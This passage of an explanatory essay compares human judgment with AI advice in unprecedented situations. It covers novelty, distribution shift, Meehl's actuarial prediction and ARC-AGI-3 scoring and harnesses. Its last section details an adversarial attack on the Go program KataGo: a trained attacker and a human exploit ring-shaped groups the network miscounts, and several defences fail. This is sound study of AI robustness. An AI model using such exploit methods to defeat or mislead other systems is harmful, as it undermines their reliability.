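# Human Judgment and AI Advice in Unprecedented Situations

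## What counts as unprecedented and how to compare people with machines

People now make many decisions with advice from machines. A doctor reads a risk score before sending a patient home, a pilot follows an autopilot's guidance, and an official asks a language model how a rival government might respond. Most cases resemble earlier ones. When one does not, a common view is that the person should take over, because people reason from common sense while machines repeat their training data. This is a standard argument for keeping a *human in the loop*, which means that a person must approve or correct a machine's output, or be able to override it. Testing this view empirically requires a definition of "unprecedented" and a fair way to compare a person with a machine.

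An *unprecedented situation* differs, in a way that matters to the decision, from everything the judge, human or machine, has learned from. Chadwick, Chao and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* that nothing is novel in itself, only by comparison with some experience or memory. A situation can therefore be unprecedented for one judge but not another. A new event that doesn't affect the decision doesn't count as unprecedented. If a planning program assumes that missiles fly at most 50 km and one flies 51, the event is technically new to the program, but it will rarely change what anyone should do.

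### Four degrees of novelty

Driving gives an everyday example of each degree.

1. *A new instance of a known kind.* A driver turns into a street she has never been on. It has kerbs, lanes and parked cars like the others.
2. *A new combination of known things.* She has driven on snow and she has driven through roundabouts. Now she meets a roundabout under snow.
3. *New rules.* She hires a car in a country where traffic keeps to the other side of the road.
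4. *A new regime.* A regime is a period in which the same underlying rules hold, so that past patterns predict future ones. For years she has left home at seven to miss the jam. Then half the city's offices let their staff work from home, and the jams move to hours and roads that nobody can yet name.

When a situation has new rules, someone usually knows them, and a newcomer can read them or learn them by trial and error. In a new regime, nobody knows the rules because the evidence isn't available yet.

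In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet proposed a similar scale for machines. The lowest level, "local generalization", means handling new points from a known distribution, such as unseen photographs of cats and dogs. "Broad generalization" means handling situations that a system's makers could not foresee within a wide field like household chores. "Extreme generalization" means handling new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones, an ability Chollet credited at the time to humans and possibly some other species.

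Chadwick and colleagues rank novelty in eight levels, from new objects up to new rules, goals and events, but they warn that a higher level need not be harder to detect or handle. A visitor to a country where people drive on the left faces a new rule but knows it from the first minute. In a simulated mission they describe, an AI agent controls a fighter jet that must destroy an ammunition store while evading two missile launchers. The agent succeeds as long as the missiles' range stays constant. When that one number increases, the agent does not detect the change, and it keeps sending aircraft that the launchers shoot down.

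People can also easily misjudge what is new to a machine. Chollet separates situations that the system has never met from those that neither the system nor its developer has met, because a developer who has met a situation can build the answer into the system. Novelty is harder to judge for language models because they learn from enormous amounts of text. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a task can be unfamiliar to the user and absent from the stated aims of training, yet closely resemble something in the training material.

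### Distribution shift

Machine-learning researchers describe the same problem in terms of probability, as *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a system learned from and the cases it is now used on. Let *x* be what the system observes about a case and *y* the right answer. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) classifies shifts by which part of the joint probability distribution of *x* and *y* changes.

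In *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs, p(*x*), changes while the relationship between input and answer, p(*y*|*x*), stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learns from daytime images and then has to work at night. In *label shift*, some answers become more common, as when more patients have flu in winter but the symptoms of flu are unchanged. In *concept shift*, p(*y*|*x*) itself changes, so identical inputs can have different right answers at different times, as *Drift Happens* (2026) puts it. For example, a road that used to be jammed at eight o'clock on Tuesdays may now be empty at that time.

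The driver in the snow faces something like covariate shift. What she knows about snow and about roundabouts is still true, but she lacks practice with the two together. The commuter faces concept shift. Her old lessons are now false, so more experience of the same kind would only make her more confident in the wrong answer. In *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines*, Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024) observe that the main theories of statistical learning assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones, and that no general guarantee exists when they don't.

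### Meehl's formulas and the broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* in 1954, two years before the Dartmouth conference where the field of artificial intelligence took shape. He asked whether a clinician or a statistical formula predicts better when both have the same information and there are only a few possible outcomes, such as whether or not a prisoner will reoffend if released.

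In an early comparison of formulas with expert judgment, the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored Illinois parole candidates in 1928 on 21 factors, one point each, and added up the points. Only one of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Two prison psychiatrists also made predictions. Of the men the first expected to reoffend, 30 percent did, and for the second the figure was 51 percent. Burgess's sum matched the better figure, and it produced a prediction for every man, whereas the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain". Later reviews found similar results. Grove and colleagues compiled 136 such comparisons in 2000. Formulas clearly did better in 46 percent of them and clinicians in fewer than 6 percent, and the rest were roughly even.

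Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, argues that this result was inevitable given how Meehl set up the contest. Whoever makes the prediction has only the record to go on, so people with identical records all get the same number. Under the usual ways of scoring probabilities, such as the Brier score (the squared gap between forecast and outcome), the number with the best average score is the share of that group for whom the event happened. A formula that counts past cases estimates that share directly, and a clinician can at best equal it. This assumes that the future group behaves like the past one. If it behaves completely differently, Recht adds, neither the clinician nor the actuary can predict reliably.

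Meehl himself supplied the famous exception. Suppose a table shows that a Professor Glotz goes to the movies on 90 percent of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows this would lower the estimate to nearly zero, but the table does not include injuries. The person has two separate advantages: they have a fact that the table lacks, and they understand how a broken leg affects a trip to the cinema without needing records of similar cases.

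Meehl did not think this vindicated clinicians in general, because people also see broken legs that are not there. He wanted someone to count how often clinicians are right when they say a case is different, and to ignore them if their hit rate is below the table's. The book ends with the line "always the actuary will have the final word". The arithmetic supports him. An *override* (a person's decision to reject the machine's recommendation) for a real broken leg turns a wrong prediction into a right one. An override for an imaginary broken leg lowers the chance of being right from 90 percent to 10 percent, so two false alarms lose more correct predictions, on average, than one true alarm gains.

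### When intuition deserves trust

Other psychologists had watched experts do very well without formulas. Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who picked a good course of action almost at once, usually without comparing it with any other. Daniel Kahneman, by contrast, had spent his career documenting errors of intuition. After several years of working through their differences, they reported in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that they agreed on most of what mattered. They concluded that intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must contain valid cues, meaning stable relationships between what a person can observe and what happens next, and the person must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses who can tell that a newborn is developing an infection meet both conditions, but stock pickers do not meet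 the first.

Skilled judgment requires valid cues and an opportunity to learn them, and the more novel a situation is, the more of these conditions it removes. Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters in a burning skyscraper where the heat shielding of the structural supports has suffered unexpected damage. Steel weakens as it always did, so valid cues probably exist, but the firefighters have had no opportunity to learn them. When the underlying relationships change, the old cues are no longer valid either, and feedback on new ones has not yet arrived. Such changes also undermine algorithms. One of Kahneman and Klein's conditions for using an algorithm is that changing circumstances are unlikely to make it obsolete.

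Confidence gives little warning that any of this has happened. In Kahneman and Klein's account, it depends largely on how coherent the available information is, and a person has no inner marker that separates a skilled intuition from a lucky or mistaken one. Experts can still recognise that a situation is anomalous, an ability Kahneman and Klein count among the signs of real expertise, but they may well do so without knowing how to respond.

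### Who looks backward

The strongest claim for human judgment goes beyond broken-leg cases and holds that people can reason against the data. In *Does AI Prediction Scale to Decision Making?* (Communications of the ACM, 2025), Felin and Sako argue that AI is necessarily backward looking because its outputs are a function of its training data, and it has no mechanism for going far beyond them. People, they argue, can reject the evidence, form a theory and run an experiment that produces new evidence. Their example is Airbnb, whose founders went ahead when investors and lodging experts saw no sign that strangers would rent rooms from one another. Ilievski and colleagues give a related reason for human flexibility, which is that people bring strong common-sense assumptions about physics and behaviour to a new case, often in the form of causes, while statistical systems typically depend on correlations.

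Human experts rely on the past too. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill made this point in 1952 in answer to doctors who objected to statistics by arguing that every patient is unique. If that were so, he wrote, the clinical approach would fail as well, since doctors also choose treatments by what they have seen before. Kahneman and Klein endorse Herbert Simon's similar view that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". Ilievski and colleagues trace common sense to evolution and experience, so it also depends on the past, though a longer one than any single career.

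Hill's reply seems right as far as it goes, and it narrows the dispute. Everybody reasons from the past, but how much of the past carries over varies, and so does the judge's ability to learn from the situation as it unfolds. Felin and Sako's premise is weakest on learning, because an AI system's output depends on what it takes in now as well as on its training. As evidence, they cited a set of hidden puzzles on which people still outscored every AI system. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results on a newer test from the same series, made of unfamiliar games. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median tested human on 96 percent of the levels, and it wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules while it played. These results show a mechanism of the kind that Felin and Sako said was missing, though not that a machine would have founded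 Airbnb.

### Two kinds of AI advisor

An *AI advisor* is any system whose output a person can act on, and there are two very different kinds. The first is the fixed statistical model, such as Burgess's sum or a hospital risk score. Someone chooses the variables, fits the weights and puts the model to use. The model can't take account of any fact outside those variables, and it goes out of date. Recht notes that medical risk assessments can stay unchanged for decades although they lose their value within years.

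The other is a language-model system that can search for current information, reason through it in steps and revise its answer. The model runs inside a *harness*, the software that controls what the model remembers and how it acts, and the harness can matter as much as the model. OpenAI reports in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled once the harness let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories.

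Professor Glotz's broken leg shows why it matters whether a machine is a fixed model or a system that can search and reason. An actuarial table cannot take the leg into account, but a language model can draw the obvious conclusion if someone mentions it. The person keeps an advantage only when the machine does not receive the fact, which may happen often in a hospital ward or a cockpit. A fixed model's failure in a new situation therefore proves little about systems that search and reason. Formulas have outperformed human judgment for seventy years, but on repeated cases with the same few outcomes, so their record is also poor evidence that a language model will cope with something that has never happened.

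### Three traps

Whether humans beat a machine depends on which humans are compared. The ARC-AGI puzzles, the series that Felin and Sako cited, require the solver to infer a hidden rule from a few examples. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisers' technical report, members of the public could solve 100 percent of the second edition, meaning that two to ten people tried each task and at least two solved it. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* calculates from the organisers' counts that average human performance on one 120-task set was 53 percent or lower. A machine that solved 60 percent would therefore do better than the average tester but worse than the testers combined. The sensible benchmark is whoever would otherwise do the job, such as a trained pilot in a cockpit, an ordinary motorist in place of a robotaxi, or a whole team where a team decides.

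Human baselines also become outdated. Researchers usually test a group of people once and keep using that score while new models arrive every few months. The best system that Felin and Sako could cite was OpenAI's o3, unveiled in December 2024, and their conclusion about what AI cannot do held for less than two years. Reports that people outperform machines should therefore include the date and the name of the model.

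The last trap is relying on famous incidents, which people remember because they ended dramatically. The research movement that Klein helped to found took shape after one, when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Airbnb's success is the same kind of evidence, since founders who defied the data and went bankrupt seldom become examples. Without the *base rate*, or how often events of a given kind have happened in the past, nobody can tell a good judge from a lucky one. Meehl's remedy was to count. Even when each event happens only once, we can count how often a certain kind of judge did well across new situations.

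Three questions apply to any such event. Who did better alone, the person or the machine? Did the better one have a fact that the other lacked, reason better from the same facts, or act sooner? And what would the two have done together? The last is the hardest to answer, because the record usually shows only what one of them did. The hope is for *complementarity*, a result in which person and machine together beat the better of the two alone. This depends on how far their mistakes fall on different cases. Ilievski and colleagues reported that, as of 2024, human-AI teams in many domains did worse than the best model or the best person working alone.

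## Games with unexplained rules: ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 video games without instructions, released on 25 March 2026 by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded. The rules are new to the player, who can learn them only by trying moves and watching what happens. People and AI systems both play the games without preparation, and the foundation counts their moves.

The series began with static puzzles. In ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, the solver infers the hidden rule that turns one coloured grid into another and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with puzzles that require longer chains of reasoning. The foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), reports that people need about 300 seconds for an ARC-AGI-2 task, compared with 30 for an ARC-AGI-1 task. Language models did badly on these puzzles until they could reason in steps before answering. By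 November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed best scores of 98.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8 percent on ARC-AGI-2.

The foundation suspects that practice explains part of this. A lab can have a model invent puzzles of the same type, solve them, check the answers and train on the solutions, millions of times. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the model referred to colours by the number code used in ARC puzzles, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code. So the foundation kept 110 of the 135 new games private and deliberately made them unlike the 25 it published.

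### The test

At each turn the player sees a 64 by 64 grid of cells, each in one of 16 colours, and picks one legal action. The legal actions vary by game and can include up to five keys, an undo key and a click on any cell. The player knows which actions are available but not what they do, what the coloured shapes are or how to win.

The foundation describes four abilities that a player needs. *Exploration* means acting to get information. *Modelling* means using what one has seen to understand how the game works well enough to predict the next screen. *Goal-setting* means working out what to aim for, and *planning* means finding a way to reach that goal and changing the plan when something unexpected happens.

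The designers built the games using only what psychologists call core knowledge, the understanding that things hold together and move as wholes, shapes have an inside and an outside, objects fall and bounce, and some objects pursue aims. They ruled out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They also checked that the games differed from one another. If one program that solved two games was half as long as two separate programs together, the games were probably too alike.

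In the public game ls20, the screen looks like a maze from above. Pressing an arrow key moves a small block one step unless a wall is in the way. Each step also shortens a bar at the edge of the screen, and when the bar runs out, the player loses one of three lives. The player can learn all this by exploring. Somewhere in the maze is a marked tile, and when the block touches it, a symbol in the corner of the screen changes. Elsewhere a framed square contains its own symbol. The player isn't told that the two symbols should match or that the square is an exit. A player who heads straight for the square finds that it won't open and has to guess why. Once she has the idea, she can plan to touch the tile until the symbols match and then reach the exit before the bar runs out. Later levels add more things to change and lengthen the route.

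The first level of each game is a tutorial. Random key presses win the first level of ls20 once in 355 attempts, though the foundation normally allows a level to be won this way at most once in 10,000. Of the 13 people who tried ls20 in the foundation's tests, six finished all seven levels.

### How the score works

A player can solve a maze by trying everything, so finishing is weak evidence of understanding. The foundation therefore counts actions. Thinking is free: a model may reason at length or run code between moves, and only moves that affect the game add to the count. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives this formula for each level that the AI completes:

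level score = (human baseline actions ÷ AI actions)², with a maximum of 1.15

An unfinished level scores zero. A game's score is the average of its level scores, with each level weighted by its number because later levels require more understanding. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels that the AI finished. The total score, which ARC Prize calls Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE), is the unweighted average over all games.

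Suppose a game has five levels and the AI finishes four.

| Level | Human baseline | AI | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 actions | 20 actions | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 20 | 16 | 1.15 (1.56 before the cap) | 3.45 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 40 | unfinished | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 6.70. Dividing by the sum of the weights, 15, gives a game score of 44.7 percent. The ceiling for four finished levels is 10/15, or 66.7 percent, so it does not lower this score.

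Squaring sharply lowers the score of an AI that uses more actions than the baseline. An AI that finished everything with twice the baseline's actions would get 25 percent, which could easily be misread as solving a quarter of the games. With five times the actions it would get 4 percent, and the foundation stops the attempt at that point to save money. A model with a score of 0.5 percent has therefore left nearly all the levels unfinished.

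### What "humans solve 100 percent" means

The baseline comes from members of the public invited by the foundation to a test centre in San Francisco. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458 participants, while the technical report, which counts attempts at 414 candidate games, reports 486. A session lasted 90 minutes and paid about $130, plus $5 for each game solved. Participants saw each game once and got no instructions. Staff asked them to wrap up after 20 minutes on a game and made them stop after 30.

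For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed it by how few actions they took and uses the upper median as the baseline, which is third place out of four or five. It originally used the second-best player, but found that one lucky early choice could then set the standard for a level. The median is still a demanding baseline on late levels because it excludes anyone who gave up earlier, so the AI is compared with the typical player who completed the level.

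As with ARC-AGI-2, "100 percent" means that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game finished it. The designers revised or dropped games that failed this test. The figure therefore reflects how the foundation chose its games, and the players' success rate was much lower. ARC Prize published the results of 342 attempts at the 25 public games, of which 145, or 42 percent, reached the end. All ten players finished the game r11l, but only two of 12 finished sp80 and two of 14 finished bp35. OpenAI estimated from the same records that the average tester would score 48 percent on the public set, which is easier than the private one.

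Some of those failures probably reflect impatience more than inability. The median unsuccessful attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, far short of the limit, and a $5 bonus gives players little reason to persist with a baffling game. Even so, 42 percent is the fairer comparison for an ordinary person facing unfamiliar rules alone.

### From 0.5 to 100 percent

At the launch in March, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among the leading models, with 0.5 percent on the semi-private set. This set contains the 55 hidden games that the foundation uses to test commercial models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.4 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.2 percent. The later models GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 also scored below 1 percent. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes how the foundation reviewed 160 of their runs to find out why.

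Scores then rose quickly. On 9 July GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 percent, and on 24 July Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 percent. In early September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness. It scored 99.9 percent with what the foundation calls a provider adapter, a harness built around the developer's own way of managing a model's memory. Astra also beat the median tested human on 96 percent of levels.

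ARC Prize announced its results for the year on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had become the first model to reach 100 percent, using a provider adapter. With the standard harness, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2 percent, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent. The table gives the month of each model's result.

| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
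|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The foundation also ran a public competition that required winning programs to be open source and able to run offline. Tufa Labs won it with 72.56 percent, and the $700,000 grand prize went unclaimed. The foundation is now working on ARC-AGI-4, due in early 2027, which should test whether a system can produce new ideas.

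In July, the best models still scored below OpenAI's estimate for the average tester on these games. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored above that estimate, even with the standard harness and on harder games than the estimate was based on. ARC Prize tested people and models separately, so its results don't show how a person and a model would do together, though a human partner could have added very little to a system that scored 100 percent.

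### Why the harness changes the score

GPT-5.6 Sol's result puzzled OpenAI's staff because the same model had solved long-standing problems in mathematics and finished commercial video games. They looked into the harness in July and found that two settings affected the result.

Models like GPT-5.6 Sol write out private reasoning before they act. The foundation's harness deleted this reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a list of past moves and its own brief notes. Once this record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. Each screen has 4,096 cells, so the model could see at most about its last forty screens. The model kept earlier lessons only if they were in its notes.

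OpenAI kept the reasoning and used a setting called *compaction*, which summarizes old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, the tripling mentioned earlier, while the model produced a sixth as much text. It thought less before each move because it no longer had to interpret the screen from scratch. The provider adapter with which GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent also keeps the reasoning and summarizes old material.

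Other researchers changed how the model worked on the problem. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe Schema, a harness in which the model writes its theory of the game as a program. The model tests the program against the game's history so far, corrects it where its predictions fail, and then plans inside it, where mistakes use up no moves. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35 percent on the public games, against 13.3 percent in the foundation's harness. The Schema score is somewhat inflated because the team reran games that scored below 80 with more reasoning effort and kept the better result. Similar designs on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* reached 99 to 100 percent on the public games in July. One of them, Retrodict, requires the model to show that a proposed rule would have predicted the recorded history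 before it can make another move.

These written world models save actions because a player can test most ideas about the rules against what has already happened in the game. With only a vague impression of the rules, the player has to test each idea by taking new actions.

### Was the ability in the model?

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, takes the gap between 62.7 and 99.9 percent as evidence that the surrounding software produced the headline score. Her best evidence is that Astra, with its reasoning effort set to "none", still scored 96.7 percent through the provider adapter, 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort in the standard harness. She also points out that the most widely shared comparison, 99.9 percent for Astra against 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, used the adapter for Astra and the standard harness for GPT-5.6 Sol.

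In March the foundation itself leaned towards this view. It planned to keep harnesses off its official leaderboard because it thought a generally intelligent system wouldn't need help designed for the task. It had hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games and then tried them on the others. In a variant of the game tr87, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent. In bp35 the model scored 0 with or without it. The harness's designers had evidently built in some strategies that suited certain games.

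The provider adapter is a different kind of help, because it contains nothing about the games. It keeps the model's earlier reasoning, which every human tester could do without help. A tester who forgot her reasoning after each key press and had only her notes would also play badly, but nobody would conclude that she couldn't learn. Chollet accepted a version of this argument in July. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he allows general-purpose settings that any customer can use and that nobody developed for the test. He thinks they may create a parity problem between providers, but considers it tolerable if the foundation reports settings and costs. ARC Prize's current *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* includes results from both harnesses.

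The scores also separate the effect of the model from that of the software fairly well. Changing the model while keeping the software roughly constant raised the score a great deal. With the standard harness, it rose from 7.8 to 62.7 percent in two months. When both models could keep their reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3 percent and GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent, even though Astra faced the harder games. Good memory did not make Sol a strong player. Astra's ability to learn a new game came mostly from the model itself, and the standard harness kept it from using that ability fully. For Schema and its relatives, the credit is more evenly split between the model and the software, because people supplied the method of writing down a theory and testing it.

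That division may not last. The technical report predicted that the best general ideas would move from outside software into the models, as step-by-step reasoning had. This seems to have happened with GPT-6 Astra, which ARC Prize observed inventing its own compact notation to track the state of a game and plan moves.

Two doubts remain about what the scores mean. First, by September developers had had the public games for six months, and the technical report had warned that labs could train on synthetic lookalikes. The private games differ enough to limit the benefit of such practice but not to rule it out, so the models may have been familiar with the genre even though the rules were new to them. Second, *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) argues that matching people's efficiency doesn't show that a model formed the same abstractions or revised the same hypotheses. That matters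 for predicting how the model will behave elsewhere, though a player that consistently needs fewer moves than most people has clearly learned something that works.

### What people bring to a new game

The human testers also brought prior knowledge to the games. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Rachit Dubey, Pulkit Agrawal and colleagues measured how much of people's skill at a new game comes from what they already know. They built a simple platform game in which a figure climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a hostile creature, picks up a key and takes it to a door. Players finished in about two minutes without any explanation of these objects.

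Then the team changed the pictures but kept the underlying game the same. In one version, plain coloured blocks replaced the ladder, key, spikes and door, and people took about twice as long. In another, misleading pictures showed treats such as ice-cream cones where the dangers were. Other versions hid which parts of the screen were objects, or made things of the same kind look different from one another. When these kinds of familiar information were removed together, the average time rose from two minutes to more than 20.

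The researchers also tested a program that learned the game by trial and error, with no prior knowledge of the world. It needed about four million actions, equivalent to 37 hours of continuous play. Its performance stayed about the same when plain blocks replaced the drawings, because it did not rely on prior knowledge of what objects such as ladders are for.

Dubey and colleagues' result measures how much common sense helps, and it supports part of the case for human judgment. Prior knowledge let people do in minutes what took the program days. But people were fast because the new game resembled the world they knew, and they slowed down roughly tenfold when it no longer did. The ice-cream cones are worse than missing information because they make experience a source of error, as it was for the commuter whose traffic jams moved.

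ARC-AGI-3 falls between the original platform game and the stripped versions in how much prior knowledge players can use. Its designers removed cultural hints by excluding keys, arrows and colour codes, but kept objects, walls, gravity and the idea that similar things behave alike, which Dubey and colleagues found especially important to human players. Its 100 percent solvability depends on that choice. Games that violated core knowledge would also be new, but the testers might have done far worse than 42 percent on them.

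Language models belong with the humans in this comparison because, unlike the trial-and-error program, they start with vast knowledge, including a great deal about games.

### What such games leave out

The games change only when the player acts, so a model can take as long as it likes on each turn without lowering its score, whereas a pilot with a failed engine has limited time to think. Cost doesn't affect the score either. GPT-6 Astra's run that scored 99.9 percent cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. A human tester, who got through about nine games in a session, cost around $14 a game plus the $5 bonus.

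Mistakes in these games also have minor consequences. Many games have an undo key, and a player can restart the current level at any moment. Undoing and restarting both use up actions, and the foundation argues that counting actions captures some of the risk of careless exploration, but the worst outcome is still a low score. Pressing a key to see what it does is a good way to learn ls20, but that kind of experiment would be the wrong way to learn about a drug's side effects or a rival's air defences. Doing well in the games therefore shows little about how an AI system or a human tester behaves when they may not get a second try.

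The games also contain no other people. Some objects chase the player or pursue their own goals, but none of them lies, bargains, panics or changes its behaviour because it has guessed what the player is thinking.

The player has to discover the goal, but the goal is exact, and the screen shows whether a level is complete. By contrast, someone who closes a city's schools in the first week of an epidemic has to weigh infections against lost lessons and lost income before anyone knows how large each will be. Months later, the people affected may still disagree about whether the decision succeeded.

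## Failures a person would notice: Go programs and easy questions

Unlike anything in the ARC-AGI-3 games, an opponent in the board game Go can study the player and look for a weakness. Programs have beaten the best human Go players since 2016, when AlphaGo defeated the champion Lee Sedol four games to one. KataGo, a free program that David Wu released in 2019, is even stronger. Yet researchers found a way to beat KataGo that an amateur can learn, even though a beginner can easily defend against it.

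KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests promising moves and estimates the chance of winning from any position. Before each move, it searches ahead through possible continuations. The amount of search is measured in *visits*. With more than about 128 visits per move, KataGo plays better than any person.

### How researchers found the attack

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learned only from its own moves, and could check how KataGo's network would respond to any position. It began with random moves against early, weak versions of KataGo and faced stronger ones as it started to win.

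The attacker first learned to exploit the end of the game, which comes when both players pass. It scattered stones in an area that KataGo had practically won. KataGo, playing without search, passed too early, and under the strict scoring rules for computer Go it lost the whole area because of the stray stones. The attacker won 99.9 percent of games this way. When the researchers barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, the attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

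So they trained a new attacker against the corrected version, with about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The new attacker exploited a deeper flaw and won 97 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72 percent of 50 games.

The attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats every human, yet the attacker is a poor player and ordinary amateurs beat it.

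Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and an amateur player with expert knowledge of the game, studied the attacker's games and then used its strategy without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program that was the strongest available on a public Go server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone.

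### Rings of stones

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points beside a group are its *liberties*. A player captures a group by filling all its liberties. When two opposing groups have trapped each other, the one with more liberties usually survives, because its owner can fill the other group's liberties first.

In Pelrine's attack, the attacker first places a small group where KataGo is likely to surround it. KataGo's stones form a ring, called a cyclic group, around the small group. The attacker then builds a wall around the ring. Unless KataGo acts, the attacker can fill the ring's liberties and capture all of it.

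KataGo usually misses several chances to escape. For most of the game it puts its chance of winning above 99 percent, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. In one of Pelrine's games, the program could no longer save its ring after move 189, but it didn't resign until move 237.

Wu's explanation, in the discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, is that the network counts liberties by passing messages between neighbouring points. In effect, each stone passes on a count of the liberties in one direction, and the next stone adds its own. This works for a group with ends, but in a ring the messages can keep circulating, so the network counts the same liberties two or three times. If a ring has six liberties and the enemy group inside has eight, the ring is losing the race, but a network that counts the six twice gets twelve and evaluates the ring as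 safe.

Wu found that the misjudgment disappeared when he edited a position to break the ring, even if the inner group was still surrounded. He was more than 70 percent confident in the general account. He estimated that large, vulnerable rings appear in fewer than one in 1,000 natural games, so a network trained on natural games gains almost nothing by learning to count these rings properly.

A person who traces the ring with a finger notices when she arrives back where she started. Her idea of being surrounded also applies to any shape, even one she has rarely seen. In the four degrees of novelty, the ring counts as a new combination of known things, like the roundabout under snow. KataGo had plenty of practice with capturing and long chains of stones, but it had learned a shortcut that fails when a chain closes on itself.

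People also used the strategy more successfully against other Go programs than the attacking program did. Without further training, the attacker won only 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero, another very strong program, and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo. Pelrine beat Leela Zero with the same strategy, and other players have since used it against ELF OpenGo and several more. People could do this because they understood the flaw that the programs shared, whereas the attacker had learned to exploit KataGo in particular.

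### Three defences

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested whether KataGo could learn to handle rings. Wu was already starting a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08 percent, from positions with rings on the board. Versions trained this way defended well against the original attacker. The researchers then trained that attacker further, and it won 65 percent of games against the December 2023 version at 4,096 visits. With more search, at 65,536 visits, the attacker won 27 percent, according to *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' own summary. In February 2024 Wu added positions from the new attacks to the practice games. With another round of training, the researchers produced an attacker that beat the next version too.

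Tseng and colleagues also trained KataGo and the attacker against each other in a nine-round arms race. Finally, they built a Go program on a different kind of network, a vision transformer, to see whether KataGo's neighbour-to-neighbour design caused the problem. The table shows how often a newly trained ring attack beat each defended program at 65,536 visits.

| Defence | Games won by the new attack |
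|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions (May 2024 version) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against an attacker | 42% |
| A different kind of network | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder, and each fixed attack was easy to stop, but the programs did not learn the general idea. To a human player, the new rings differ only slightly from the old ones and are no harder to defend against, but each variation could be a new problem for the programs. Commenting on *Beyond the Board*, Wu pointed out how many variations there are: a ring can be large or small, solid or loosely connected, and the group inside it can be safe, doomed or still undecided. Practice covers some of these cases but not others.

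The transformer has a different design but the same weakness, so message-passing between neighbours, which is part of Wu's explanation, can't be the only cause. The rarity of rings in practice games is still a plausible cause, and Tseng and colleagues suspect the training method, in which a program learns from games against itself.

Training against rings also did not fix other kinds of flaws. One new attack led KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit, and a rule against repeating positions then stopped it from recapturing. The attack won 91 percent of games at 512 visits.

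Developers have continued to fix these failures case by case. In a 2026 interview with Lantz in *Go Lives*, the Go teacher Nate Morse describes players who look for positions that KataGo misreads so that its developers can train it on them.

### How much the Go case proves

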